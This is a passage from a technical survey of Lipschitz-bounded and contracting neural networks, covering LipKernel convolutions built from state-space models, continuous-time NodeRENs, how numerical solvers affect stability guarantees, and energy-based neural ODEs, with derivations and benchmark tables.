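An SLL residual block has only one activation layer. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues extend block factorization to residual blocks with several activation layers. The skip connection adds blocks in the corners of the matrix, so the matrix is no longer tridiagonal. They factor it as LDLᵀ, where L is block lower-triangular with identity blocks on its diagonal, and choose the weights so that every block of D is positive. On 121 mostly small tabular datasets, they report accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL.

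With this rewriting, a user can also train a feedforward network first and then continue training it as an LBEN, which has more freedom. On CIFAR-10, a small SLL network certified 55.5% of test images at radius 36/255, and 40 more epochs as an LBEN raised this to 56.2%. An LBEN trained from a random start certified only 36.1%. Since an LBEN can represent the SLL network exactly, its lower result must come from training or overfitting.

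For convolutions, the rewriting also requires inverses and square roots, which turn a 3 × 3 filter into one as large as the image. Havens and colleagues added a penalty to keep the outer parts of these filters small, but the filters' size still prevented the researchers from scaling to Tiny-ImageNet.

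## Convolutional networks described as dynamical systems (2022 to 2026)

One can treat a convolutional layer as an ordinary layer with a weight matrix, but the matrix is huge and repetitive. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 input and 64 output channels, it has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or 4.3 billion entries, although a 3 × 3 kernel (the sliding set of weights) contains only 36,864 weights. The 2019 matrix inequality would need a multiplier for each of the 65,536 outputs, and the resulting Lipschitz bound would hold only for 32 × 32 images.

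Convolutional sandwich layers avoid this matrix, but every evaluation needs either Fourier transforms or a kernel as large as the image. They also assume circular padding, which wraps the image around at its edges, whereas ordinary networks usually pad it with zeros.

In 2022, Patricia Pauli, Frank Allgöwer and others at the University of Stuttgart began developing a third approach, and Wang and Manchester later joined them. They describe a convolution as a small dynamical system that moves across the signal, so the description stays the same size however long the signal is.

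### Filters with a short memory

A one-dimensional convolution with a three-tap kernel computes

v(i) = K₀u(i) + K₁u(i−1) + K₂u(i−2) + b.

Here u(i) is a vector with one entry per channel and each K is a matrix. Engineers call this a finite-impulse-response filter, because a single pulse at the input affects the output for a limited time, in this case three steps. If the state x(i) stores the last two inputs, u(i−2) and u(i−1), the filter becomes

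x(i+1) = Ax(i) + Bu(i), v(i) = Cx(i) + Du(i) + b,

A = [0, I; 0, 0], B = [0; I], C = [K₂, K₁], D = K₀.

A and B only shift inputs through the memory, so all the trainable weights are in C and D. Convolutions in neural networks usually use the input one step ahead as well as the one a step back, which is the same filter with its output shifted by one position.

An image has two directions instead of one direction of time. Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems*, therefore used a model with two states, which Roesser had introduced for image processing in 1975. One state, x₁, moves down the image, and the other, x₂, moves along each row:

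x₁(i+1, j) = A₁₁x₁(i, j) + A₁₂x₂(i, j) + B₁u(i, j),

x₂(i, j+1) = A₂₁x₁(i, j) + A₂₂x₂(i, j) + B₂u(i, j),

v(i, j) = C₁x₁(i, j) + C₂x₂(i, j) + Du(i, j) + b.

They computed the matrices with symbolic software, which was too slow for large layers. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *State space representations of the Roesser type for convolutional layers*, gave a formula that reads them directly from the kernel. For a 3 × 3 kernel with entries K₀₀ to K₂₂, they are

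A₁₁ = [0, 0; I, 0], A₁₂ = [K₂₂, K₂₁; K₁₂, K₁₁], B₁ = [K₂₀; K₁₀],

A₂₁ = 0, A₂₂ = [0, I; 0, 0], B₂ = [0; I],

C₁ = [0, I], C₂ = [K₀₂, K₀₁], D = K₀₀.

The state x₂ stores the last two pixels of the current row, as in one dimension. The state x₁ stores partial sums of what earlier rows contribute to outputs further down. With 64 channels in and out, the model has 256 states at each position. Pauli and colleagues proved that no smaller Roesser model exists when the layer has as many output channels as input channels and the corner matrix K₂₂ has full rank.

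### One inequality per layer

Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*, replaced the single large matrix inequality with a small one for each layer. Let w = σ(v) be the layer's output after the activation, and let two inputs differ by Δu. The layer is incrementally dissipative for the positive definite matrices X₋ and X if

Σ Δw(i)ᵀXΔw(i) ≤ Σ Δu(i)ᵀX₋Δu(i).

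In words, the output difference as measured by X is never larger than the input difference as measured by X₋. It is enough to find a matrix P ≻ 0 and a multiplier Λ, with one entry per channel, such that

[P − AᵀPA, −AᵀPB, −CᵀΛ; −BᵀPA, X₋ − BᵀPB, −DᵀΛ; −ΛC, −ΛD, 2Λ − X] ⪰ 0.

The proof resembles the one for RENs. Multiplying from both sides by (Δx, Δu, Δw) gives

V − V₊ + ΔuᵀX₋Δu − ΔwᵀXΔw ≥ 2(Δv − Δw)ᵀΛΔw ≥ 0,

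where V = ΔxᵀPΔx and V₊ is its value at the next position. When this is added up along the signal, all the V terms cancel except the first and the last. The last has a minus sign, so dropping it is safe. The first is zero because zero padding means that the memory starts out empty. Extra zeros at the end don't matter either, since they leave the size of the input difference unchanged.

Pauli, Allgöwer and Gramlich (2024) extended the layer conditions to images. The matrix inequality has the same form, except that P must be block-diagonal, with one block P₁ for x₁ and one block P₂ for x₂. The P₁ terms cancel down the columns and the P₂ terms cancel along the rows, but a term mixing the two states would not cancel in either direction. In one dimension, searching over P gives the exact gain of a linear filter on signals of unlimited length. In two dimensions, because P must be block-diagonal,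 the test is sufficient but not necessary, even without an activation.

To get a bound for the whole network, use each layer's output matrix X as the next layer's input matrix X₋. The inequalities then form a chain,

‖Δu‖²_X₀ ≥ ‖Δw₁‖²_X₁ ≥ … ≥ ‖Δy‖²_Xₘ,

where ‖q‖²_X stands for the sum of qᵀXq over all positions and m is the number of layers. Setting X₀ = γ²I and Xₘ = I gives the Lipschitz bound γ. Other choices for the two end matrices let a designer weight some input channels or output classes more heavily.

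The matrices between layers carry information about direction that is lost when each layer is bounded separately. In the network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the first layer satisfies its inequality with X₀ = 1, Λ = I and X₁ = [1, 1; 1, 1]. (This X₁ is only semidefinite, which the argument allows.) The output layer needs X₁ ⪰ W₁ᵀW₁, which holds with equality, so γ = 1. If X₁ must be a multiple of the identity, the best bound is 2, the product of the layers' spectral norms.

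For fully connected networks, the layer conditions together are equivalent to the 2019 inequality. For convolutions they are slightly weaker, because all positions in a channel share one multiplier, but the bound holds for inputs of every length. Pauli and colleagues compared the methods on random three-layer convolutional networks. The 2019 method gave tighter bounds for short inputs, but its computing time rose steeply with input length. The new method outperformed the variant with one multiplier per layer once inputs were longer than 15 samples. In a network that ends in a fully connected layer, only that layer restricts the input to one size.

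### Kernels from the controllability Gramian

These inequalities test a finished network. The first direct parameterization based on them, for one-dimensional convolutions, appeared in 2023. *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restates it and extends it to images.

The construction first finds a suitable P, using only the upper left part of the layer's matrix,

F = [P − AᵀPA, −AᵀPB; −BᵀPA, X₋ − BᵀPB].

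With T = P⁻¹, two Schur complements show that F ≻ 0 exactly when

T − ATAᵀ − BX₋⁻¹Bᵀ ≻ 0.

To satisfy this, set the left-hand side equal to HᵀH + εI for a free square matrix H. The solution is

T = Σₖ Aᵏ(BX₋⁻¹Bᵀ + HᵀH + εI)(Aᵀ)ᵏ.

Control engineers call such a sum a controllability Gramian. It measures how strongly inputs can move each part of the state. For most systems the sum has infinitely many nonzero terms, but here A shifts every input out of the memory after a few steps, so the sum stops after a few terms. With three taps, A² = 0 and two terms remain.

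The second step computes the kernel. Factor F as RᵀR and use the Cayley transform to get U and V with UᵀU + VᵀV = I. With a free positive diagonal matrix Ψ, set

[C, D] = √2·Ψ⁻¹VᵀR, Λ = Ψ², X = 2ΨUᵀUΨ.

By another Schur complement, the layer's inequality requires

2Λ − X ⪰ Λ[C, D]F⁻¹[C, D]ᵀΛ.

Adding X to the right-hand side, 2ΨVᵀVΨ, gives 2Ψ² = 2Λ, so the requirement holds with equality. The construction can produce every kernel that satisfies the layer conditions, except for boundary cases that ε excludes. If a kernel satisfies its inequality with slack, increasing X removes the slack and only makes the next layer's condition easier to meet.

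A moving average over three samples serves as a numerical example. For one channel, take X₋ = 1 and choose H so that HᵀH + εI = diag(3/2, 1/2). Then T = diag(3, 3/2), P = diag(1/3, 2/3) and F = I/3. With Ψ = 1, V = (1, 1, 1)ᵀ/√6 and U = 1/√2, the formulas give K₀ = K₁ = K₂ = 1/3 and X = 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. Long constant signals come arbitrarily close to this bound. For a signal with a single sample, the output is u/3 and the bound is three times too large, because the certificate doesn't depend on signal length.

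### LipKernel

Images are harder, because the equation for T generally has no solution of the required block-diagonal form. Pauli and colleagues construct one by exploiting the fact that x₂ evolves independently of x₁ (A₂₁ = 0). They compute T₂ = P₂⁻¹ first, with the one-dimensional formula applied to A₂₂ and B₂. The kernel entries in A₁₂ and B₁, which are all its rows except the first, are free parameters. Once these and T₂ are known, a Schur complement leaves a condition on T₁ = P₁⁻¹ alone,

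T₁ − A₁₁T₁A₁₁ᵀ − Q̂ ≻ 0,

where Q̂ collects everything that flows into x₁ from the row memory and the current pixel:

Q̂ = A₁₂T₂A₁₂ᵀ + B₁X₋⁻¹B₁ᵀ + N(H₂ᵀH₂ + εI)⁻¹Nᵀ, N = B₁X₋⁻¹B₂ᵀ + A₁₂T₂A₂₂ᵀ.

H₂ is the free matrix from the formula for T₂. A finite sum again gives T₁.

Only the first row of the kernel, [C₂, D], remains. Split F into F₁ for x₁, F₂ for x₂ and the input together, and F₁₂ for the coupling. Choose Λ so that 2Λ⁻¹ − C₁F₁⁻¹C₁ᵀ is positive definite, factor this matrix as GᵀG, and factor F₂ − F₁₂ᵀF₁⁻¹F₁₂ as RᵀR. Then

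[C₂, D] = C₁F₁⁻¹F₁₂ − GᵀVᵀR, X = ΛGᵀUᵀUGΛ.

Most of the kernel can be arbitrarily large, so a single layer can amplify strongly, as long as later layers compensate before the output. Large entries make T₁ large and F₁ small, which forces Λ, and with it X, to be small. The next layer must then have small weights or pass on a small X in turn.

To keep 2Λ⁻¹ large enough, Pauli and colleagues make each diagonal entry exceed a weighted sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of C₁F₁⁻¹C₁ᵀ. Taking absolute values ignores cancellation between channels. With three or more output channels, this can rule out multipliers that would also work, so LipKernel can't produce every network that satisfies the layer conditions. The fully connected layers use the same formulas as sandwich networks, and these formulas can produce every layer that satisfies the corresponding inequality.

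After training, the user reads the kernel from the state-space matrices and runs an ordinary convolution. The matrix factorizations and inverses needed for training do not depend on image size. For 64 channels and a 3 × 3 kernel, training needs only a few of them, on matrices with at most 192 rows, whereas a sandwich layer needs 544 inverses for a 32 × 32 image.

### Pooling, stride and other layers

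Pooling layers shrink a signal by replacing each small window with its average or its maximum. Averaging ℓ values has Lipschitz constant 1/√ℓ, which is 1/2 for 2 × 2 windows. Taking the maximum has constant 1 if the windows don't overlap. The constant rises if they overlap, because one pixel can then change several outputs. For both kinds of pooling, the pooling constant ρ changes 2Λ − X to 2Λ − ρ²X in the layer's inequality.

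Max pooling also requires X to be diagonal, because the maxima in different channels may come from different positions, so pooling may not preserve a relation between channels. This restriction can loosen the bound. Inserting max pooling over two neighbouring samples between the two layers of the |x| network raises the true Lipschitz constant from 1 to √2, but the best bound with a diagonal X₁ is 2.

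A convolution with stride 2 moves its kernel two pixels at a time. Grouping the pixels into 2 × 2 blocks, each treated as one pixel with four times as many channels, turns the operation into a convolution with stride 1. The regrouping leaves all distances unchanged. A dilated kernel, which skips pixels, is equivalent to a larger kernel with zeros in the gaps.

Any other layer can be added to the chain if it satisfies an inequality of the same form. A block with Lipschitz bound L does so with X₋ = cI and X = (c/L²)I for any c > 0. The residual blocks that Juston and colleagues introduced in 2025 could therefore be added, although multiples of the identity discard the information about direction. The sine-and-cosine activation of Kuang and colleagues could be added using diagonal matrices, as with max pooling. The LipKernel experiments don't include these residual blocks or this activation.

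### Speed and accuracy

Pauli and colleagues measured evaluation times on a laptop for layers with random weights. LipKernel layers took from under 1 millisecond to about 100 milliseconds, depending on the number of channels and the image size. Sandwich and orthogonal layers, both in the Fourier domain, took from about 10 milliseconds to over 10 seconds. In a feedback controller, this could mean 100 updates per second instead of one every ten seconds. Part of the gap may be avoidable. Pauli and colleagues list matrix inverses among the computations needed to evaluate a sandwich layer, but a user could compute those once and store them, although the layer would still need the Fourier transforms.

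The accuracy tests used small networks trained on MNIST digits enlarged to 32 × 32 pixels. The first architecture had two convolutional layers with stride 2 and two fully connected layers. The table gives averages over three training runs. The observed constant is again a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

| Prescribed γ | Layers | Observed constant | Test accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
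|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orthogonal | 0.960 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| 1 | Sandwich | 0.914 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| 1 | LipKernel | 0.952 | 96.6% | 95.6% | 92.6% |
| 2 | Orthogonal | 1.744 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 91.8% |
| 2 | Sandwich | 1.703 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| 2 | LipKernel | 1.703 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |
| 4 | Orthogonal | 2.894 | 98.8% | 97.4% | 88.6% |
| 4 | Sandwich | 2.969 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 93.6% |
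| 4 | LipKernel | 3.110 | 98.9% | 97.5% | 91.3% |

LipKernel came second to sandwich layers throughout, usually by less than two percentage points. Its observed Lipschitz constant was 95% of the bound at γ = 1 and 78% at γ = 4. An unconstrained network reached 99.0% test accuracy but had an observed constant of 221.7 and no certified images at these radii.

As in the 2020 LBEN experiments, the attack probably missed many of the unconstrained network's weak points. With perturbations of length 3, that network still classified 59.6% of images correctly, compared with 39.7% for LipKernel with γ = 4.

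Pauli and colleagues compared LipKernel with AOL (almost orthogonal layers) on the second architecture, which used average pooling. LipKernel had the higher test accuracy at every γ, for example 91.7% against 88.7% at γ = 1. This advantage disappeared at the largest certified radius, where LipKernel scored 77.3% against 77.2% at γ = 1 and 77.8% against 80.4% at γ = 2. LipKernel's observed Lipschitz constants were 61% to 76% of the bound, compared with 78% to 95% for the first architecture. One possible reason is that the pooling constant is set by the worst case, in which all the pixels in a window change by the same amount, and the preceding convolution may rarely produce such a change.

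These experiments use MNIST, an easy dataset, and networks with only 16 and 32 convolutional channels. They don't test LipKernel on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, where sandwich layers have been tested, so the small loss of accuracy on digits may not carry over to harder images.

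## Contracting models in continuous time (2023 to 2026)

A discrete-time REN advances its state in equal time steps, but measurements do not always arrive that way. If readings come after 0.1, 0.37 and 0.9 seconds, the engineer has to interpolate them onto a regular grid or choose a very small step. The laws of mechanics also describe rates of change, so knowledge about energy or damping fits most naturally into a model of the derivative:

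ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), y(t) = g(x(t), u(t)).

Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state. If f is a neural network, the model is a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). A numerical solver computes the state at whatever times the data require. The simplest solver, Euler's method, moves forward by a time h by replacing x with x + h·f(x). A residual layer has the same formula, so a neural ODE resembles a residual network with many layers that each change the state very little.

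In continuous time, a model is contracting if two trajectories with the same input satisfy

‖xᵃ(t) − xᵇ(t)‖ ≤ K·e^(−ct)·‖a − b‖

for some K > 0 and some rate c > 0.

### RENs in continuous time

*Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Martinelli, Galimberti and colleagues, 2023) turned the REN into a neural ODE called a NodeREN. It keeps the REN's equations but replaces x(t+1) with ẋ(t). The weights of a contracting REN may not make a NodeREN contract, because x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) contracts while ẋ = 0.5x grows. Weights that make a NodeREN contract may also fail in a REN, because ẋ = −2x contracts while x(t+1) = −2x(t) diverges.

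The proof again uses V = ΔxᵀPΔx and the slope constraint Γ = 2(Δv − Δw)ᵀΛΔw ≥ 0. Now V has to fall continuously, so it is enough that −dV/dt > Γ whenever Δx and Δw are not both zero. Since dV/dt = 2ΔxᵀP(AΔx + B₁Δw), this requirement is

[−AᵀP − PA, −C₁ᵀΛ − PB₁; −ΛC₁ − B₁ᵀP, W] ≻ 0, where W = 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ.

To guarantee a rate c, subtract 2cP from the upper left block.

This inequality is simpler than the discrete-time one because it has no term AᵀPA. P appears only in the products PA and PB₁, and each product can serve as a single unknown. Martinelli and colleagues also take D₁₁ to be strictly lower-triangular, as in an acyclic REN, so the neurons need no equation solver and the differential equation has exactly one solution. The free parameters for the dynamics are the matrices X, X_P, Y₁ and U, and the construction has four steps:

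1. Form H = XᵀX + εI, with n + q rows and columns, and P = X_PᵀX_P + ε_P·I, where ε and ε_P are small positive constants.
2. Set Y = −½(H₁₁ + Y₁ − Y₁ᵀ) and Z = −H₁₂ − U. These will be PA and PB₁.
3. Split H₂₂ = D − L − Lᵀ into a diagonal and a strictly lower-triangular part, and set Λ = ½D and D₁₁ = Λ⁻¹L.
4. Recover A = P⁻¹Y, B₁ = P⁻¹Z and C₁ = Λ⁻¹Uᵀ.

Substituting these weights into the inequality gives back H, which is positive definite. As with RENs, the construction can produce every NodeREN of this form that satisfies the inequality. Subtracting c from every diagonal entry of A then guarantees a contraction rate of at least c.

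For one state and one neuron, take P = 1, H = [4, −2; −2, 2] and U = 1. The formulas give A = −2, B₁ = 1, C₁ = 1, Λ = 1 and D₁₁ = 0, so without biases the model is

ẋ = −2x + σ(x + D₁₂u) + B₂u.

The slope of the right-hand side with respect to x lies between −2 and −1, so differences between solutions decay at a rate of at least 1. The matrix inequality certifies every rate below 1, so it adds no conservatism here.

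Prescribing a Lipschitz bound or passivity condition works much as it does for RENs, with integrals over time instead of sums. For a bound γ with D₂₂ = 0, step 1 adds (1/γ)G₁G₁ᵀ + (1/γ)G₂G₂ᵀ to H, where G₁ = [PB₂; ΛD₁₂] and G₂ = [C₂ᵀ; D₂₁ᵀ], and the product ΛD₁₂ becomes the free parameter.

A NodeREN measures distances in a Euclidean norm weighted by P. *Incremental stability in $p=1$ and $p=\infty$* (2026) instead builds neural ODEs from Lipschitz-bounded maps so that distances never grow in the 1-norm (the sum of absolute entries) or the ∞-norm (the largest absolute entry). Requiring this excludes some stable systems. With the matrix [−1, b; −b, −1], for example, Euclidean distances shrink for every b, but the ∞-norm condition requires |b| ≤ 1.

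### Learning a pendulum from irregular samples

Martinelli and colleagues tested the NodeREN on a simulated damped pendulum. They trained it on noisy angles and velocities from 200 three-second runs, sampled at random times. The model had five neurons, about 150 parameters and four states. Two of the states were extras that started at zero, added because trajectories of a differential equation cannot cross. For example, a one-state REN can represent x(t+1) = −0.5x(t), but a one-state differential equation cannot, because the paths from 1 and −1 would have to cross. Adding a second state lets the paths spiral around each other.

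A NodeREN trained without the contraction constraint could become unstable when run past the three-second training period. The contracting one stayed stable over eight seconds and predicted the motion better. Ten contracting models trained with different sampling times had test losses between 0.00037 and 0.0091. The largest loss is about 25 times the smallest, so the timing of the samples mattered, although Martinelli and colleagues call the losses similar.

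A weaker alternative is to encourage contraction with a penalty. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) trains models of the form ẋ = σ(Wx + b) with a penalty that pushes the diagonal entries of W to be negative and large in magnitude compared with the other entries. The underlying theorem requires the activation function's slope to stay above a positive minimum, which rules out ReLU.

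### What a numerical solver does to the guarantee

The guarantee covers exact solutions of the differential equation, but a computer approximates them with a numerical solver. For ẋ = −10x, the exact solution shrinks to e⁻³, or about 0.05, of its starting value over a time of 0.3. Euler's method with a time step of 0.3 multiplies the state by 1 − 10·0.3 = −2 at each step, so the computed state diverges. The computed state converges only for steps below 0.2.

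More generally, let c be the contraction rate and ℓ the Lipschitz constant of f, both in the length defined by P, with K = 1. One Euler step then multiplies the squared distance between two states by at most

1 − 2hc + h²ℓ².

This is the factor from the damped iteration for equilibrium networks, and it is below 1 when h < 2c/ℓ². Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo (2021) used the estimate in *A Contraction Theory Approach to Optimization Algorithms from Acceleration Flows* to prove that Euler's method converges for contracting systems. For ẋ = −10x, the condition on h gives the exact step-size limit, 2·10/100 = 0.2.

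Fast rotation makes the step-size limit much tighter. In the system ẋ = [−1, 10; −10, −1]x, distances shrink at rate 1 while the state circles the origin. Here ℓ² = 101, so the step must stay below about 0.02. Over one step of 0.1, the true distance shrinks by about 10%, while the Euler distance grows by about 35%. Without damping, the Euler distance grows at any step size. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) shows that each Euler step multiplies the energy of a simple oscillator by 1 + h², although the true energy is constant.

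The gradient flow of a convex function allows larger steps. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant L, an Euler step of size h ≤ 2/L never increases the distance between two points. Ehrhardt and colleagues use this to build residual layers of the form x − hAᵀσ(Ax + b) with ReLU activations, which are 1-Lipschitz for h ≤ 2/‖A‖². An SLL layer with T = ‖W‖²I is a layer of this form with the largest allowed h.

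The problem persists with more accurate solvers. Runge–Kutta methods evaluate f several times per step, but with a step of 0.3 on ẋ = −10x, the popular fourth-order version still multiplies x by 1.375 at each step. As *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (2023) points out, every explicit Runge–Kutta method, meaning one that solves no equation at each step, fails at some step sizes to preserve the property of never increasing distances. In *Contractivity of Runge-Kutta methods for convex gradient systems*, Sanz Serna and Zygalakis (2019) even found Runge–Kutta methods that can fail to contract at any step size, however small, on systems that follow the gradient of a convex function.

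The implicit Euler method does preserve contraction. It defines the next state by x₊ = x + h·f(x₊), with the unknown on both sides. If Δ and Δ₊ are the differences before and after the step, multiplying by Δ₊ᵀP gives

‖Δ₊‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖·‖Δ₊‖ − hc‖Δ₊‖²,

so distances shrink by at least the factor 1/(1 + hc) for any h. For ẋ = −10x and h = 0.3, that factor is 1/4. Applied to a NodeREN, the method produces a discrete-time REN that satisfies the REN contraction condition with the same P and with multiplier hΛ. But its neurons generally depend on one another in loops, so each step again requires an equilibrium solver.

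The solver also affects what the model learns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues showed in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) that the trained model approximates a modified equation that depends on the solver. Suppose the true system is ẋ = −10x, the samples are 0.1 seconds apart, and training takes one Euler step per sample. The best fit of the form ẋ = ax satisfies 1 + 0.1a = e⁻¹, which gives a ≈ −6.3 instead of −10. Switching to an accurate solver afterwards would make the predictions worse. *ResNet After All?* (2020) presents an algorithm that checks for this dependence during training. Every 50 training steps, it evaluates the model with a more accurate solver and reduces the step size if performance drops significantly.

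### Stability from a learned energy function

Many mechanical and electrical systems have the form

ẋ = (J − R)∇H(x),

where H is the stored energy and ∇H its gradient. The skew-symmetric matrix J moves energy around without loss, and the positive semidefinite matrix R dissipates it. *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs* (2022) gives a version that contracts by design, with constant J and R = γI (here γ is a damping coefficient). The damping has to be strong enough relative to J, and the theorem asks for more of it when the curvature of H varies widely.

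Cheng, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations*, guarantee only that every trajectory approaches one equilibrium. Two trajectories may move apart on the way, which gives the model more freedom than contraction with a fixed P. The energy function is H(x) = ½‖g(x)‖², where g is a bi-Lipschitz network with bounds 0 < μ ≤ ν. Such a g is invertible, so H has exactly one minimum, x*, where g(x*) = 0. Ordinary networks compute matrices S(x) and L(x), and the model sets

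J = S − Sᵀ, R = LᵀL + εI.

The term with J cancels in the derivative of H, which leaves dH/dt = −∇HᵀR∇H ≤ −ε‖∇H‖². Because g changes distances by at least the factor μ, ‖∇H‖² is at least μ²‖g‖² = 2μ²H. The energy therefore decays at a rate of at least 2εμ². It also lies between ½μ²‖x − x*‖² and ½ν²‖x − x*‖², so

‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ (ν/μ)·e^(−εμ²t)·‖x(0) − x*‖.

The printed theorem gives the rate as ε, but its proof gives εμ². The experiment used μ = 0.1, ν = 2 and ε = 0.01, so the guaranteed rate is 0.0001 per second, one hundredth of the printed rate. At that rate, the bound takes almost two hours to halve. It also allows the state to move up to 20 times its initial distance from equilibrium before it returns. The trained model settled much faster than the bound guarantees.

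Adding an input term B(x)u and choosing the output y = B(x)ᵀ∇H gives dH/dt ≤ uᵀy, so the model is passive. This inequality relates each trajectory to the resting state, not to other trajectories, so it does not imply a Lipschitz bound.

The experiment used 2,000 states of a damped double pendulum and their exact derivatives. Cheng and colleagues compared their model with two others of about 15,000 parameters each, which correct an unconstrained vector field whenever a learned Lyapunov function would not decrease fast enough. Their model fitted the derivatives better. In simulations that started with both joints within 90 degrees of hanging straight down, its error went to zero over time, while one competitor sometimes settled at the wrong equilibrium and the other oscillated. A real double pendulum can also balance upright, which a model with a single equilibrium cannot reproduce.

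### Sharp conditions for firing-rate and Hopfield networks

Two older continuous-time networks, common in neuroscience, are simpler than NodeRENs. The firing-rate network is ẋ = −x + σ(Wx + Bu), and the Hopfield network is ẋ = −x + Wσ(x) + Bu. The Hopfield equation also appears in the differential-equation proof for LBENs, which fails for some W. Gokhale and colleagues derived contraction conditions for both. With activation slopes between 0 and 1, a firing-rate network contracts at rate c if some P ≻ 0 and positive diagonal Λ satisfy

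[2(1 − c)P, −P − WᵀΛ; −P − ΛW, 2Λ] ⪰ 0.

This is the NodeREN condition with A = −I, B₁ = I, C₁ = W and D₁₁ = 0, but with a non-strict inequality. W satisfies the Hopfield version exactly when Wᵀ satisfies this one.

Gokhale and colleagues call their conditions sharp. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, a longer paper by the same team, explains that this means the tightest conditions obtainable with their method, which combines the neurons' slope constraints with multipliers. Some contracting networks may not satisfy them. An exact test for a given P would have to check 2ⁿ combinations of slopes for n neurons. For symmetric W, however, the condition gives the best possible rate, which is 1 − α when the largest eigenvalue α of W is between 0 and 1.

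For W = [0, b; −b, 0], the discrete-time network x(t+1) = σ(Wx(t) + Bu(t)) satisfies its condition only for |b| < 1, while the continuous-time condition allows |b| < 2. For larger |b|, as in the earlier LBEN pair with weights 3 and −3, no fixed P gives contraction for all slopes between 0 and 1, so the continuous-time condition is as permissive as a fixed P allows in this example. In general, any W that satisfies the contraction condition also gives a well-posed LBEN, but the converse does not hold.

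### Weights that depend on the input

The NodeREN formulas compute A and B₁, so they cannot hold them at −I and I. Gokhale and colleagues solve for W instead. A Schur complement turns their condition into

(P + ΛW)ᵀΛ⁻¹(P + ΛW) ⪯ 4(1 − c)P.

For c < 1, this holds exactly when Λ^(−1/2)(P + ΛW)P^(−1/2) equals 2√(1 − c) times some matrix S of norm at most 1. Rearranging gives

W = 2√(1 − c)·Λ^(−1/2)SP^(1/2) − Λ⁻¹P.

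Unconstrained matrices X and Y define S = X(I + XᵀX)^(−1/2) and P = YᵀY + εI, and the diagonal entries of Λ are exponentials of free parameters. For one neuron, with r = √(P/Λ), the formula becomes w = 2√(1 − c)·s·r − r². This weight has an upper limit of 1 − c and no lower limit. It needs no lower limit because a negative (inhibitory) weight never slows the decay of ẋ = −x + σ(wx).

Gokhale and colleagues used the formula in an equilibrium network whose weights depend on its input:

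x* = σ(W(u)x* + B(u)).

Feedforward networks compute X, Y, the diagonal of Λ, and B from the input u, so each input gets its own contracting system with exactly one equilibrium. On MNIST, this network reached 99.33% accuracy with 89,000 parameters, compared with 99.1% for Winston and Kolter's network with 84,000. On CIFAR-10 with augmented training data, it reached 82.3% with 134,000 parameters, compared with 82.0% for Winston and Kolter's with 854,000.

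The comparison also lists an LBEN at 98.2% on MNIST, which matches the 2020 LBEN with 80 neurons and γ = 5. Unlike that LBEN, the new network has only local Lipschitz bounds, because its W changes with u and the output's sensitivity can grow with the size of the equilibrium. It therefore has no prescribed γ from which to compute a certified radius.

### A separation principle

A controller often needs the full state, which an observer has to estimate. For linear systems, engineers can design the controller as if it saw the true state, design an observer separately, and connect the two. This is the separation principle, and it fails for nonlinear systems in general. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* proves a version for a plant ẋ = F(x, u) under four conditions:

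- With the true state available, the controller u = k(x) makes the plant contract at rate c₁.
- The observer contracts at rate c₂.
- The observer is correct, so the plant's true trajectory is one of the observer's own.
- The controller has Lipschitz constant ℓ₁, and F has Lipschitz constant ℓ₂ with respect to u.

Let e(t) be the size of the estimation error and d(t) the plant's distance from its equilibrium. As with a correct REN observer, contraction makes the error decay, here with e(t) ≤ e(0)·e^(−c₂t). The wrong estimate disturbs the plant by at most ℓ₁ℓ₂e(t), which gives

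d′(t) ≤ −c₁d(t) + ℓ₁ℓ₂e(t).

The disturbance decays to zero, so the plant converges too. The plant need not be stable without control, and the combined system need not contract. The plant may still move away from its equilibrium at first. With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 2, ℓ₁ℓ₂ = 10 and e(0) = 1, the distance d(t) of a plant that starts at its equilibrium satisfies d(t) ≤ 10(e⁻ᵗ − e⁻²ᵗ), a bound that rises to 2.5 before it decays.

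For a plant modelled as a firing-rate network, controller and observer design both reduce to linear matrix inequalities (LMIs). A linear controller u = Kx changes the weight matrix to W + BK, and an observer that feeds back the output error through a gain L changes it to W − LC. In each case, a change of variables makes the contraction condition linear in the unknowns.

The team tested the method on a two-tank system, which they modelled with eight tanh neurons. They added a slow integral controller, which keeps adjusting the input until the output matches its target. The system's output followed a target that changed in steps. The earlier paper used integral control alone in its two-tank test, and its theory required a plant that already contracted. The proof for the integral controller assumes that the slopes of the activation functions stay above some positive number. The slope of tanh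 approaches zero for large inputs, so the guarantee applies only while the neurons' inputs stay within a bounded range.

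## Linear dynamics combined with Lipschitz-bounded networks (2025 and 2026)

A discrete-time REN has to solve an equation for its neurons at every time step, although it doesn't need a numerical solver for a differential equation. Even an acyclic REN with q neurons needs about qT successive operations for a sequence of T inputs. A REN with 152 neurons that reads a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, over 784 pixels, needs 119,168 successive operations. Graphics processors (GPUs) are poorly suited to this because they get their speed from doing many operations at once.

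RENs also need many parameters. Connecting q neurons freely takes about q² weights, while dividing them into L equal layers takes about q²/L. For 1,000 neurons, that is about a million weights with free connections and about 100,000 with ten layers. Layers require some weights to be zero, and the direct parameterization of a REN cannot keep them at zero.

Several models from 2025 and 2026 avoid these costs by combining linear dynamical systems with separate static networks that have a Lipschitz bound.

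### The robust recurrent deep network

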